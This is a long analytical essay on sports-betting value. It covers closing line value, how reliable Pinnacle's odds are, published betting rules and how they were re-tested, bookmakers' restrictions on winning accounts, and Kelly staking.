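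### Closing line value

Buchdahl's method compares odds at the moment of the bet. Once betting closes, a bettor can also calculate closing line value, which is the amount by which the odds they took exceed the closing odds, preferably with the margin removed from the closing odds.

Suppose the bettor takes odds of 2.10 on the team in the morning. By the start, Pinnacle has cut its odds on the team from 1.95 to 1.90 and raised those on the opponent to 2.00. The fair odds on the team are now 1.95, so the closing line value is 2.10/1.95 − 1, or 7.7%. If Pinnacle's odds had moved by the same amount in the other direction, the fair odds would have been 2.05 and the closing line value 2.3%. If the fair closing odds are the true odds, the closing line value equals the bet's expected profit.

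Many people leave the margin in, which would mean the first bet beat the close by 10.5% (2.10/1.90 = 1.105). Sports Models KB's *Pinnacle API*, a guide for people who build betting models, contains a worse mistake. Its sample code subtracts the closing odds' implied probability from the model's own probability and never uses the odds the bettor took. In its example, the bettor takes 1.85, Pinnacle closes at 1.80 and the model's probability is 55%. The bettor has beaten the closing odds by 2.8% before allowing for the margin, but the code returns −0.6%. With this formula, an overconfident model would appear to have closing line value on every bet it recommended.

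### Why closing line value shows up faster than profit

A winning bet at 2.00 earns one unit and a losing bet costs one, so the profit on any single bet is mostly luck. Closing line value does not depend on the result and varies much less. Buchdahl puts its standard deviation at about 0.1 for even-money bets, compared with about 1 for profit.

If one bet has a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* bets has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. For a bettor's edge to be *z* standard errors above zero, it must equal *zσ*/√*n*. Rearranging gives the number of bets:

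*n* = (*z* × *σ* / edge)².

With an edge of 5% and *z* = 2, a common threshold for ruling out luck, a bettor needs (2 × 1/0.05)², or 1,600, bets to detect the edge from profit, but only (2 × 0.1/0.05)², or 16, to detect it from closing line value. Halving the edge quadruples both numbers. Profit also varies more at longer odds, with a standard deviation of about 2 at odds of 5.00.

| Edge | Profit at odds of 2.00 | Profit at odds of 5.00 | Closing line value |
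|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,600 bets | 6,400 bets | 16 bets |
| 3% | 4,444 bets | 17,778 bets | 44 bets |
| 2% | 10,000 bets | 40,000 bets | 100 bets |

Buchdahl estimates that detecting a 5% edge takes several thousand bets using profit and perhaps 50 using closing line value. These estimates imply a stricter threshold of about *z* = 3.5, which gives 4,900 and 49 bets. After the table's 1,600 bets, a bettor with a true edge of 5% has only an even chance of being two standard errors ahead, because half of such bettors will have had worse luck than average. Raising that chance to 84% takes 3,600 bets, or 36 with closing line value. The formula also assumes that the bets are independent, but sixteen bets placed on the same morning in response to one injury are closer to a single bet.

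Sixteen bets can show that someone beats the closing odds, but the larger problem is that only results can show whether those odds are accurate. If the odds are systematically wrong on the kinds of bets this person makes, measuring closing line value over more bets won't reveal the error.

This matters particularly for Buchdahl's method, which builds in some closing line value. A bettor who takes 2.10 when Pinnacle's fair odds are 2.00 is 5% ahead of Pinnacle, and will still be ahead at the close unless those fair odds rise to 2.10 or higher, which would be a large move. Strong closing line value then mostly confirms that the bettor followed the method.

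Buchdahl also tested 952 football bets that were good value at other bookmakers when judged against Pinnacle's odds. At the bookmakers that took the bets, the odds later fell or stayed the same in 756 cases, and the average fall was 3.94%. He says 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance. The result shows that other bookmakers' outlying odds tend to come back into line, but it doesn't establish his explanation that bettors exploited the generous odds and forced bookmakers to cut them. The same pattern would appear if bookmakers copied Pinnacle after a delay or corrected their own mistakes.

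### Beating the closing odds and still losing

In American betting forums, people who have lost money for months reassure each other that positive closing line value means they will win eventually. Whelan, in *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, tested this claim on bets on which team would win, across 3,670 NBA games from 2022–23 to 2024–25. He collected licensed American bookmakers' odds at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before it, and used the median of their last odds as the closing line, without removing the bookmakers' margin. He sorted all the quotes into ten equal groups by closing line value.

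About half of the quotes beat the closing line. Of the five groups with positive closing line value, three made no profit. In the second-best group, the odds averaged 5% better than the closing odds, but the profit was only 0.2%. Only the top group made a sizable profit, 11.4%.

The bookmakers' margin explains why the profit was only 0.2%. Whelan puts the margin in this market at 4.5% of stakes, so a bet at the closing odds returns about 0.955 per unit. Odds 5% better return 1.05 × 0.955, or 1.003. The expected profit, after allowing for the margin, is therefore 0.3%, almost exactly the actual figure. Whelan's result counts heavily against the forum version of the idea and rather supports Buchdahl's. In an even contest, a bettor has to beat closing odds of 1.95 by 2.6% to break even, and closing odds of 1.909 by 4.8%.

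Whelan also objects that the advice doesn't tell anyone how to get closing line value. He grouped quotes by how their prices later changed, so nobody could have chosen the top group in advance. Among quotes taken a day before the game, the best group made 16% and the worst lost 25%. Someone who bets early without useful information will get a mixture of the two and lose the margin on average.

In college basketball, Whelan found that the easiest way to get closing line value was to back big underdogs early. The closing odds on these teams were so poor that bettors who got much better odds still lost money. Removing the bookmaker's margin by dividing each implied probability by the sum of the implied probabilities would hide part of this problem.

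### When the closing odds are wrong

Closing line value can also understate a bettor's skill. Buchdahl concedes that bettors with new forecasting models may at first show no closing line value, because Pinnacle doesn't yet know that their bets are informative. Suppose such a bettor knows that a team has a 55% chance of winning and backs it at 1.95. Pinnacle doesn't react, and its fair closing odds are still 2.00. The closing line value is −2.5%, which suggests a losing bet, but the expected profit is 0.55 × 1.95 − 1, or 7.3%.

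Partial reactions are probably more common. In 2021 and 2022, when Pinnacle's opening price on a golfer differed from Data Golf's by at least 5%, Pinnacle moved 28% of the way towards Data Golf's price by the close. When the gap was at least 15%, it moved 41% of the way. If a model's price were exactly right, the movement in the odds would reflect less than half of the model's advantage. For bettors whose own stakes move the odds, closing line value can overstate their advantage, because some of it comes from their own opinion.

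Price moves before the close can also be mistaken. Moskowitz found such moves in NBA point spreads, and *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* found them in the odds for some baseball games. Neither study shows that they affect Pinnacle's closing odds, but a bettor can't assume that the last price is always the most accurate.

In European football, Pinnacle's closing odds pass at least the simplest check of accuracy. *Odds and Winning* (2019) fitted a statistical correction to the closing odds on 27,821 matches, allowing for league and season, and applied it to 9,520 later ones. The original odds favoured the actual result in 50.5% of the later matches. The corrected odds did so in only eight more matches, and calibration barely changed. Betting at Pinnacle whenever the corrected probabilities implied a profit lost 228 units on 5,007 bets, but the size of that loss is unreliable because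 the code paid winning bets on the draw at the away team's odds.

### The 2026 re-test

In May 2026, the newsletter Networked repeated Buchdahl's test on his own data from 22 European leagues. It removed Pinnacle's margin by the power method to get fair odds, then staked $1 whenever the best odds at another bookmaker were higher. Buchdahl collects his "pre-closing" odds on Friday afternoons for weekend matches and on Tuesday afternoons for midweek ones. The data include the best closing odds only from 2019–20.

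The third row of the table is the second row minus the last. The standard errors are calculated assuming typical odds between 2.00 and 3.00.

| Pinnacle odds used | Bets | Expected profit | Actual profit | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-closing, from 2012–13 | 31,247 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Closing, from 2019–20 | 23,418 | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Closing, 2019–20 to 2022–23 | 16,612 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
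| Closing, from 2023–24 | 6,806 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The longest record agrees closely with Buchdahl's. It also shows that Pinnacle's football odds, unlike its opening odds in golf, were already a good yardstick a day or more before many matches. The closing odds did equally well until 2023. After that, the bets earned less than half of what they should have, and Networked concluded that Pinnacle's closing odds no longer reliably predicted results in these leagues.

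The figures don't justify this conclusion. The gap between 4.2% and 1.9% is 2.3 points, which is between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors. Even if Pinnacle's odds had been perfect, luck would have produced a gap at least this large, in either direction, between 6% and 18% of the time. Networked lists luck as a possible explanation but still states the decline as a fact.

Two further points weaken the case that Pinnacle got worse. First, the earlier period's result is uncertain too. The shortfall grew from about 0.2 points to 2.3, but the standard error of that change is 1.4 to 2.0 points, so the change is at most 1.5 standard errors. Second, Networked chose the starting point after seeing on a chart that profits had slipped from around the 17,000th bet. Anyone who looks for the worst recent stretch in a long record will find one that seems unusual.

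Another selection from the same data shows how much results vary. In the three English divisions below the Premier League, the bets made a 7.5% profit, compared with an expected 4.0%. The profit of $281.87 implies about 3,800 bets, so the 3.5-point gap is 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors. That is slightly more surprising than the recent shortfall, and in the opposite direction. The gap is too small to show that Pinnacle's odds were unreliable in these divisions, although Networked rightly raises the possibility that they underestimated some outcomes there.

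The recent figures can't show that Pinnacle's odds are efficient either, because they are compatible with both the full 4.2% profit and no profit. At odds of 3.00, it would take about 15,000 bets for a true shortfall of 2.3 points to reach two standard errors. The method has found about 2,300 bets a season since 2023, so collecting enough would take another three or four seasons.

A better test would compare the accuracy of Pinnacle's probabilities with that of other bookmakers' season by season, using every match instead of only those where a bookmaker offered unusually good odds. Much of the luck would cancel out because all the forecasts would be scored on the same results.

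### Other explanations for the shortfall

If the shortfall is real, selection could explain part of it even if Pinnacle's forecasts haven't become worse. The method involves betting only when another bookmaker disagrees with Pinnacle, and the true probability often lies somewhere between their estimates. Suppose a bookmaker's odds of 2.10 imply a 46% chance after removing its margin, while Pinnacle's imply 50%. Using Pinnacle's estimate, the expected profit is 5%. If the best estimate gives Pinnacle 90% of the weight, the chance is 49.6% and the expected profit is 4.2%. With equal weights, the chance is 48% and the expected profit is only 0.8%.

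Data Golf found the same effect in its own forecasts. In head-to-head bets in 2021 and 2022, golfers it gave an average 57.0% chance of winning won only 55.1% of the time. Bookmakers choose the pairs for these bets and prefer players they consider evenly matched, so when Data Golf makes one player a clear favourite, it has often overrated that player. Its forecasts were well calibrated in three-player bets, where bookmakers have to use the groups from the tournament.

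Selection affected Buchdahl's method before 2023 too, so it explains a decline only if the disagreements between Pinnacle and other bookmakers changed. Some evidence suggests they did. The closing-odds test found about 4,200 bets a season up to 2022–23, nearly twice the recent number. If other bookmakers now copy Pinnacle faster, they will have removed many of their simple mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining disagreements may be cases where they know something Pinnacle doesn't. But the number of bets would also fall if the database included fewer bookmakers or had gaps in Pinnacle's odds.

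Networked also mentions Buchdahl's explanation that arbitrage bettors push Pinnacle's closing odds in the wrong direction. Suppose each team has fair odds of 2.00, and a soft bookmaker offers 2.20 on the home team. Arbitrage bettors take that price and cover themselves by backing the visitors at Pinnacle. If Pinnacle mistakes their bets for informed ones, its fair odds might move to 2.04 on the home team and 1.96 on the visitors. A third bookmaker's odds of 2.00 on the visitors would then appear to offer an expected profit of 2% when the real figure is zero.

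The same distortion makes the bet on the home team look worse than it is, with an expected profit of 7.8% instead of 10%. Arbitrage could therefore push actual profits above or below the expected figure, depending on which bets the method finds more often. To explain the timing, arbitrage would also have to have increased around 2023, and Networked gives no evidence that it did. If Pinnacle can identify such bets, it has a reason to give them less weight, because Grant and colleagues found that the arbitrage bets placed with Pinnacle and the Asian firms lost about as much as random ones.

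Pinnacle's behaviour may have changed, at least in golf. According to Data Golf, someone betting at random there lost 3.7% of stakes in 2019 and 2020 but 5.6% in 2022, more than at Bet365 on the same type of bet. Pinnacle had often posted odds first, on Monday, but by 2022 it usually waited until late on Tuesday morning and stayed close to other bookmakers' prices. A bookmaker that follows the market adds less information to it. Golf is a small part of Pinnacle's business, though, and this change came before the football shortfall.

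### The end of Pinnacle's public data feed

Any test of Pinnacle's odds also depends on accurate records of them. For years, Pinnacle offered its odds through a public data feed (API). James Whitfield's *Pinnacle Shut Down Their API. Here's What We Did About It* reports that Pinnacle closed public access in July 2025 and now gives access only to selected high-value bettors and commercial partners. Sports Models KB describes the public data as systematically out of date since mid-2025, and its *football data co uk* recommends that users of Buchdahl's database use Bet365's odds or market averages instead. Pinnacle Odds Dropper's *Pinnacle sportsbook live odds access* (2025) reports that visitors to Pinnacle's website who aren't logged in also see delayed odds.

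Out-of-date odds would create the kind of shortfall that Networked found. Suppose a team's fair odds are 2.00 until its best striker drops out, and then rise to 2.20. Another bookmaker raises its odds to 2.12, but the database still has Pinnacle's old price of 2.00. The bet appears to have an expected profit of 6% but has an expected loss of 3.6%. The method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it selects bets on which bookmakers' odds differ widely, and a stale price can easily produce such a difference.

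The feed's closure cannot be the main explanation for the early part of the shortfall, because profits began to slip in 2023–24, almost two years before the feed closed. Only the 2025–26 season could have been affected. If that season supplied a third of the 6,806 bets, its results would have to be about seven points below expectation to account for the whole gap. Networked's closing odds also came from the comparison site Oddsportal, which may have had its own source for Pinnacle's prices. Separate results for 2025–26 would show whether the problem got worse after July 2025.

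The closure also makes Buchdahl's method more expensive to use, since a live bettor needs current odds even more than a researcher does. Several firms sell them. SharpAPI's *Sportsbook API* advertises Pinnacle's odds with the margin removed and automatic detection of profitable bets, on paid plans from $79 to $399 a month. OddsPapi's *Pinnacle Sports Odds API* listed nearly 100 types of Pinnacle bet on each of five Premier League matches on 30 October 2026. A bettor who pays $79 a month and makes 4% on stakes must bet almost $2,000 a month to cover the subscription, at bookmakers that may soon limit the account.

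These sellers benefit if customers believe Pinnacle's odds are still the standard. Whitfield's firm, Odds-API, has the opposite interest, because it lost Pinnacle's feed and now sells odds from Betfair's exchange and the Asian bookmaker SingBet as replacements. But he points out that, for bets on individual American players' statistics, Pinnacle buys its odds from another firm and accepts only small stakes. Bettors therefore have little reason to treat those odds as the product of informed betting, whichever seller they use.

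## Simple rules that exploit outlying odds and public attention

Buchdahl's method is to bet when a firm's odds are too high compared with those of one sharp bookmaker. A bettor can instead compare each firm's odds with the average across all firms, which doesn't require deciding which bookmaker is best. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested this on ten years of football odds and then with their own money.

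### A rule based on average odds

Their rule takes the odds of up to 32 bookmakers on a result and bets on it if the best odds are higher than

1 / (1/average odds − 0.05).

Average odds of 2.20 imply a probability of 45.5% before the margin is removed. Subtracting five percentage points leaves 40.5%, which corresponds to odds of 2.47. If any bookmaker offers more than 2.47, the rule is to bet there.

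The five points cover the bookmakers' margin and leave some expected profit. In 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, and away teams about 3.7 points less often. A home team with average odds of 2.20 therefore has about a 42.1% chance of winning, which makes its fair odds 2.38. A bet at 2.47 has an expected profit of about 4%.

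Because the rule subtracts the same five points at all odds, it demands a much bigger discrepancy on unlikely results.

| Average odds | Best odds must exceed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.62 | 8% |
| 2.20 | 2.47 | 12% |
| 3.40 | 4.10 | 20% |
| 6.00 | 8.57 | 43% |

The rule therefore bets mainly on favourites and fairly even contests. Its bets in the historical data had average odds of 2.30, and only 2.1% were on draws.

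### From simulation to real money

Kaunitz and colleagues tested the rule in four stages, always with $50 stakes. The standard errors in the table assume that the profit on one bet has a standard deviation of 1.15 times the stake, which is typical at these odds.

| Stage | Period | Bets | Return | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, closing odds | 2005 to mid-2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% | 0.5 |
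| Simulation, odds one to five hours before kick-off | September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% | 1.4 |
| Paper bets | March to April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% | 5.7 |
| Real money | April to September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% as reported | 7.1 |

The first simulation is the largest but least realistic, since nobody can wait for the closing odds and then bet at them. For the second, the researchers wrote programs that recorded odds continuously on 31,074 matches and bet on each match the first time the rule allowed it. In the third, a person checked the bookmaker's website before recording each bet, and in the fourth, the person actually placed each bet.

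The researchers chose the figure of 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.10 on historical data. A value of 0.06 was just as profitable but produced half as many bets. The 3.5% return is therefore not a fully independent test of the rule. But tuning one number can't easily produce a profit seven standard errors above zero, and the later stages used the rule unchanged.

The real-money result is much weaker evidence. A profit of $957.50 on 265 stakes of $50 is a return of 7.2%, not the reported 8.5%. The higher figure would be right if the average stake was about $42.50, and bookmakers did cut some of the stakes. But the reported combined return of 6.2% on paper and real bets is correct only if every stake was the full $50. With either figure, the real-money profit is only about one standard error above zero, so a bettor with no advantage would do at least as well about one time in six.

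Combining the paper bets with the real ones strengthens the evidence only a little. Kaunitz and colleagues compared the total profit of $2,086 with the profits of simulated bettors who chose matches at random and took the best odds. About one in eleven of these bettors did at least as well (p = 0.089). Some details of this comparison are inconsistent. Kaunitz and colleagues say the random bets came from matches between April and July 2015, but their table dates the real bets to 2016. They also give the random bettors' average loss as both $670 and 0.7%, but $670 would be 2.0% of the money staked.

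The case for the rule therefore rests on the simulations, and the live stages mainly show that many of the odds were really available. About 30% of the odds on the researchers' screen had already changed at the bookmaker by the time someone checked. The researchers reran the simulation with a random 30% of matches removed, and it still made a profit. But the odds that disappeared were probably not random. Bookmakers have the most reason to correct their worst mistakes quickly, so the lost bets may have been the best ones.

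### Accurate averages and inaccurate bookmakers

Kaunitz and colleagues concluded that the football betting market is inefficient, but their rule works only if the average odds are good forecasts. Suppose the average odds on a home team are 2.20, which suggests a 42.1% chance of winning, and one bookmaker offers 2.50. A bet at 2.50 has an expected profit of 5% if the average is right, but an expected loss if the outlying bookmaker is right and has included its usual margin. Thousands of such bets made a profit overall, so the truth was usually closer to the average.

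The researchers suggest that a bookmaker may offer outlying odds deliberately, to attract customers or to balance its books, so these odds need not be forecasting errors.

The paper's more direct evidence for the average is less informative than it looks. The researchers sorted results into narrow bands by implied probability and found an almost perfect straight-line relationship between that probability and how often the results happened, with an R² of at least 0.995. This tests calibration, which even a forecast that ignores the teams can pass. Sorting the matches into bands also removes most of the randomness before the R² is calculated. The betting profits are better evidence because they show that the average was usually right when it disagreed with a particular firm.

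But the average odds were slightly too optimistic about the bets the rule selected. From those odds, the researchers calculated that their bets at closing odds should win 45.9% of the time, and 44.4% won. They describe this as a close match, but with 56,435 bets the shortfall is about seven standard errors. The outlying bookmakers apparently had good reasons for some of their odds. For randomly chosen bets, the expected and actual rates were both 38.9%, so the average was accurate over all matches. If the selected bets had won as often as expected, the return would have been roughly 7%, twice the actual figure.

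This is the same selection effect that makes Pinnacle's odds less reliable when another firm strongly disagrees with them. It did not appear in the second simulation, where 47.6% of bets won, compared with an expected 46.5%. This may be because bookmakers had more outdated prices in the hours before kick-off than at the close, but the 1.1-point difference is small enough to be luck.

Random bets at the best closing odds lost 3.3%, but random bets at the best odds in the hours before kick-off gained 0.2%. Choosing the highest odds among many bookmakers in those hours was enough to cancel the margin. A bettor who can do this needs only a little information to make a profit, so making a profit at the best odds anywhere is a much easier test than making one at any single bookmaker.

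In an American study that used a similar approach, *Beating the House*, Ramesh, Mostofa and colleagues (2019) collected odds from 16 Las Vegas bookmakers on professional and college basketball and American football. They estimated a team's chance of winning from how often past teams with the same point spread had won. They backed the team if the best odds among the 16 bookmakers implied a profit given that estimate.

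One version gave more weight to spreads that many bookmakers offered, and made money in all five competitions. The other weighted each distinct spread equally, and lost money in both college sports. Ramesh and colleagues then added two thresholds and chose the values that gave the highest total profit on the same games. Their returns rose at each step, which would have happened even if the thresholds had no predictive value. They resampled their bets to check that the improvement was real, but resampling the games used to choose a threshold can't show how that threshold would perform on new games.

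Neither study tested a sharp bookmaker separately. Pinnacle and SBOBet were among Kaunitz and colleagues' 32 bookmakers, so their odds contributed to the average and may have supplied some of the bets, but the paper doesn't give returns by bookmaker. Pinnacle's low margin alone would rarely trigger the rule. For the home team with a 42.1% chance, a bookmaker that agreed with the average and had a 2% margin would offer about 2.33. To offer the required 2.47, it would have to put the team's chance at 39.7%. The rule would therefore select bets at Pinnacle almost only when Pinnacle really disagreed with the average, and the returns on those bets would help show which was the better forecast.

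### Why the experiment ended

A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started to restrict the researchers' accounts. Some bets needed "manual inspection" before the bookmaker would accept them. More often, the bookmaker refused the bet or limited the stake to less than $50. In the paper's four examples, William Hill would take about $24, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25, which would earn about six cents at an expected profit of 5%.

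The researchers gave up, partly because the restrictions also threatened to bias the experiment. If bookmakers refused the bets that most threatened their profits, the remaining bets would not be a fair sample of the rule's choices. The researchers had made less than $1,000 in total across all their accounts.

Bookmakers could identify these bettors before losing much to them, because anyone who takes only outlying odds soon shows a high closing line value. A staff analysis in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) confirms that bookmakers' restrictions follow this measure. The regulator had asked all the state's licensed bookmakers for each customer's betting limit and record against the closing line. Customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have reduced limits, and those who didn't were more likely to have raised ones. Customers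 with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status.

In December 2024, bookmakers in Massachusetts were limiting 0.64% of accounts. About 70% of the affected customers could stake less than a quarter of the normal maximum, and 13% could stake less than a hundredth. When the regulator collected the data again six months later, most customers had the same limit, even if their record against the closing odds had changed substantially.

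The British figures are higher. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025), Andrew Rhodes, writing as chief executive of Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, reported on almost 15 million active accounts at some of the largest online bookmakers. During the previous calendar year, the firms restricted 643,779 accounts, or 4.31%. They reduced the maximum stake on 2.68% of all accounts and closed 2.23% for commercial reasons, with some accounts in both groups. Of the customers with a reduced maximum, 59% were limited to less than a tenth of the usual amount.

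The two regulators' headline figures aren't directly comparable because the Massachusetts figure covers only reduced stakes. The equivalent British figure is 2.68%, about four times as high. Massachusetts also asked for the number of registered customers, while Britain counted active accounts, so people who had stopped betting may have lowered the Massachusetts percentage. Both regulators counted accounts, so a skilled bettor restricted at several firms may appear more than once.

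Rhodes also found that about 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. If these percentages apply to the whole sample, firms had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones. Most winners therefore kept their normal limits, probably because many had been lucky with a few small bets. About half of the restricted customers had lost money. This makes sense if firms judge customers by the odds they take, since someone who bets at good odds can easily be behind after a hundred bets.

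Even if bookmakers restrict only a few percent of accounts, they can stop almost anyone from using a rule like this for long, because the rule produces the betting record they look for. Most customers can then bet at advertised odds of 2.50, but those who know the odds are too high can't, which allows mistakes in soft bookmakers' odds to survive.

Kaunitz and colleagues wanted governments either to prohibit these restrictions or to make firms admit that they ban successful customers. Rhodes says that British bookmakers may restrict winners, because being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law, but that they should be open about it. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that Massachusetts became the first American state to regulate the practice, with a rule that took effect on 1 June. Bookmakers there can still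 limit accounts, but they must tell customers within 48 hours, give a specific reason and say which types of bet are affected. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* describes a dispute over whether the first notices contained enough detail.

### Wikipedia page views and tennis odds

Other rules use information that bookmakers may have ignored. In *Betting on a buzz*, Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2023) used the number of visitors to tennis players' Wikipedia pages, with data on 10,522 women's matches from 2015 to February 2020.

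For each player, they divided the page views on the day before the match by her median daily views over the past year, and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. They then subtracted her opponent's figure. The difference, which they called the buzz factor, is positive if interest in the player has risen more than interest in her opponent.

Danielle Collins had an extreme buzz factor, just under 7, when she played Jelena Ostapenko in the semi-final of the 2018 Miami Open. Collins was then little known, and her page usually had about 27 visitors a day. After she won her quarter-final, it had 39,955. Ostapenko's page had 39, up from its usual 27. Collins lost the semi-final in straight sets.

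Her defeat was not unusual. Players with more buzz than their opponents lost more often than they won, but they won more often than their odds implied. In matches from 2015 to 2018, each extra point of buzz added 0.9 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, after allowing for the odds and the two players' rankings. If interest in one player rises tenfold while interest in her opponent stays the same, her buzz factor is 2.3, which adds about two percentage points to her chance of winning.

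An error of two points is usually too small to exploit at a soft bookmaker. Bet365's average margin on these matches was about 6.5%, which adds more than three points to each player's implied probability, so the rule should find few bets. Ramirez and colleagues used the 2015–2018 estimates to bet on matches from January 2019 to February 2020, and the rule selected only 312 of more than 5,000 possible bets at Bet365's odds.

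They set the stakes by the Kelly criterion, a formula that gives a larger stake when the apparent advantage is larger. The stake, as a share of the budget, is the expected profit per unit staked divided by the odds minus one. With a 50% chance of winning and odds of 2.10, the expected profit is 5% and the stake is 0.05/1.10, or 4.5% of a fixed budget for each bet.

At the average odds of 40 to 60 bookmakers, the rule lost 6.4%. At the best odds available from any bookmaker, it made 3.1%, but the best odds on the two players typically left no margin, so random betting would have roughly broken even. At Bet365's odds alone, the rule made 17.3%, and a version that ignored rankings made 28.8%. Ramirez and colleagues considered using Bet365 alone the more realistic test, because a bettor needs only one account.

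### One wrong price

The reported profits were so much larger than the roughly 4% in earlier tennis studies that Clegg and Cartlidge (2023) checked them in *Not feeling the buzz*. They rewrote the program, ran it on the original data and got the same results, but then found that most of the profit came from a single bet.

In March 2019, Polona Hercog played Misaki Doi at the Miami Open. The data listed Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50. The average across all bookmakers was 1.85, and the highest odds at any of them were 2.10, so the 5.50 was almost certainly an error in the database. Because the listed odds were so high, the simulated bettor, following the Kelly criterion, staked 39.3% of the budget on Hercog. She won, and the bettor gained about 1.8 times the budget.

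A stake of that size implies that the model gave Hercog about a 50% chance. At odds of 2.10, the formula would have staked only about 5% of the budget, for a profit of less than 6%. The wrong price therefore increased both the stake and the payout per unit staked. Clegg and Cartlidge removed the bet and recalculated the returns.

| Version tested at Bet365's odds | Published return | Return without the Hercog bet |
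|---|---|---|
| Buzz and rankings | 17.3% | −7.4% |
| Buzz only | 28.8% | −6.3% |
| Buzz only, implied chances of 20% to 80% | 20.1% | −3.4% |
| Buzz only, implied chances of 40% to 60% | 29.4% | 12.4% |

Only the version for evenly matched players still made money, with a return of 12.4%. Clegg and Cartlidge simulated 100,000 sets of 262 random bets, and just 0.2% of the sets did as well. This overstates the evidence because the random bets had to pay Bet365's margin, so beating them is easier than making a profit. The version was also the best of several.

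In later data, from February 2020 to August 2023, the surviving version of the rule made no further profit. The estimated effect of one point of buzz fell from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, which was far from statistically significant.

Clegg and Cartlidge suggest that the market may have become more efficient. Bookmakers or their customers could have begun to use the same information. But the estimates don't establish that anything changed. Each has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so the drop of 0.8 points is only about 1.4 times its own standard error. The original effect could have been partly or wholly luck, or a smaller effect could have existed throughout. Whatever the explanation, a bettor who started using the rule in 2020 would have made no profit by 2023.

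None of these tests used a sharp bookmaker's odds alone. Such a bookmaker's low margin would have made even a small error profitable. At odds of 1.95 on each of two equal players, the margin adds only 1.3 percentage points to each one's implied probability, less than the two-point effect that a tenfold rise in page views seemed to have. But the study estimated that effect from the average odds of dozens of bookmakers, and a firm that accepts skilled bettors may never have made the error.

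The Hercog bet also matters for rules based on outlying odds, because typing errors can produce extreme outliers. With average odds of 1.85, Kaunitz and colleagues' rule bets at anything above 2.04, so it would have bet at 5.50. Equal stakes make a single error much less important. The first simulation's total profit was 1,977 times the stake, and replacing odds of 2.10 with 5.50 on a winning bet adds only 3.4 stakes. It would take about 580 such errors, or 1% of all the bets, to create the whole profit. That many errors of this size seem unlikely, but smaller ones could have raised the return. The paper-betting and real-money stages avoided the problem because a person checked the odds on the bookmaker's own website. This check is their main advantage over the much larger simulations.

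### Overreaction to recent football results

*Profiting from overreaction in soccer betting odds* (Wheatcroft, 2020) tested whether the football betting market overreacts to good and bad runs. A team that has lost several matches may have become weaker or just been unlucky. If bettors underestimate luck, they will avoid the team, and its odds will become too generous.

Wheatcroft compared each team's results with what its odds had implied. The method uses the odds on each of the team's earlier matches that season to get the probabilities of a win, draw and defeat. It then simulates those matches 512 times and adds up the points in each simulation, with three for a win and one for a draw. The team's score, called the combined odds distribution (COD) statistic, is the share of simulations in which it got fewer points than it really did, counting simulations with the same points total as half.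 A score near zero means the team has done much worse than its odds implied.

As a simplified example, suppose a team played two matches, each with a 50% chance of winning, a 25% chance of drawing and a 25% chance of losing. It drew one and lost the other, so it has one point. The chance of getting no points was 1/16, and the chance of getting exactly one was 2/16. The score is 1/16 plus half of 2/16, or 0.125. Wheatcroft left out teams that had played fewer than six matches.

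The data came from Football-Data and covered 136,011 matches in 20 European leagues from 2005–06 to 2017–18. Teams with low scores were better bets than teams with high ones. Backing every home team in the lowest 30% of scores would have made a profit over the whole period, as would backing every away team in the lowest 20%. The pattern showed little sign of weakening over time, and it was much the same whether the score covered the season so far or only a team's last few matches.

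The favourite-longshot bias can't explain this finding, because teams with low scores tend to have longer odds. In a regression that included the odds, both teams' scores still helped to predict the match result. For a home team with a 45% chance, a score of 0.25 instead of 0.75 added about two percentage points. The odds could therefore have been improved by using the scores, which anyone could have calculated from past odds and results.

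Wheatcroft attributes the error to gamblers who exaggerate how much a team's ability varies, a version of the "hot hand" belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Moskowitz's finding that American lines moved too far towards teams with good recent results is consistent with this explanation. But the football data can't show who makes the mistake. Bookmakers could misjudge form themselves, or they could judge it correctly and offer shorter odds for teams on winning runs because customers want to back them.

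Wheatcroft identified the profitable tenths after seeing all the results, so a bettor starting in 2005 would not have known whether to back the lowest tenth or the lowest half. The pattern is steady across the range of scores, so it is unlikely to be a complete accident, but a bettor who had to choose a cut-off in advance might not have earned as much.

Wheatcroft also used the highest pre-closing odds at any available bookmaker, so the result doesn't show whether the whole market underrated teams on bad runs. Only the bookmaker with the highest odds may have done so, while the sharp bookmakers had the odds about right.

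Backing the same teams at Pinnacle's closing odds would separate the two. A margin of 2% adds less than one percentage point to a home team's implied probability. In Wheatcroft's regression, a score of 0.25 instead of the neutral 0.5 corresponded to a difference of about one percentage point. If Pinnacle's odds contained the full error, the rule should therefore have made a small profit at those odds too.

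## Statistical models against the market

Wheatcroft's score corrects the odds for a single mistake. A full statistical model uses past data to estimate the probability of every result, so a bettor can use it to look for good odds in any match. The accuracy the model needs depends on how the bettor turns its probabilities into stakes.

### The growth identity

If a bettor reinvests everything, each result multiplies the bankroll. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the starting money. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, so the bankroll's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which each result changes it. This average is called the growth rate. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly showed how to choose stakes that maximize it.

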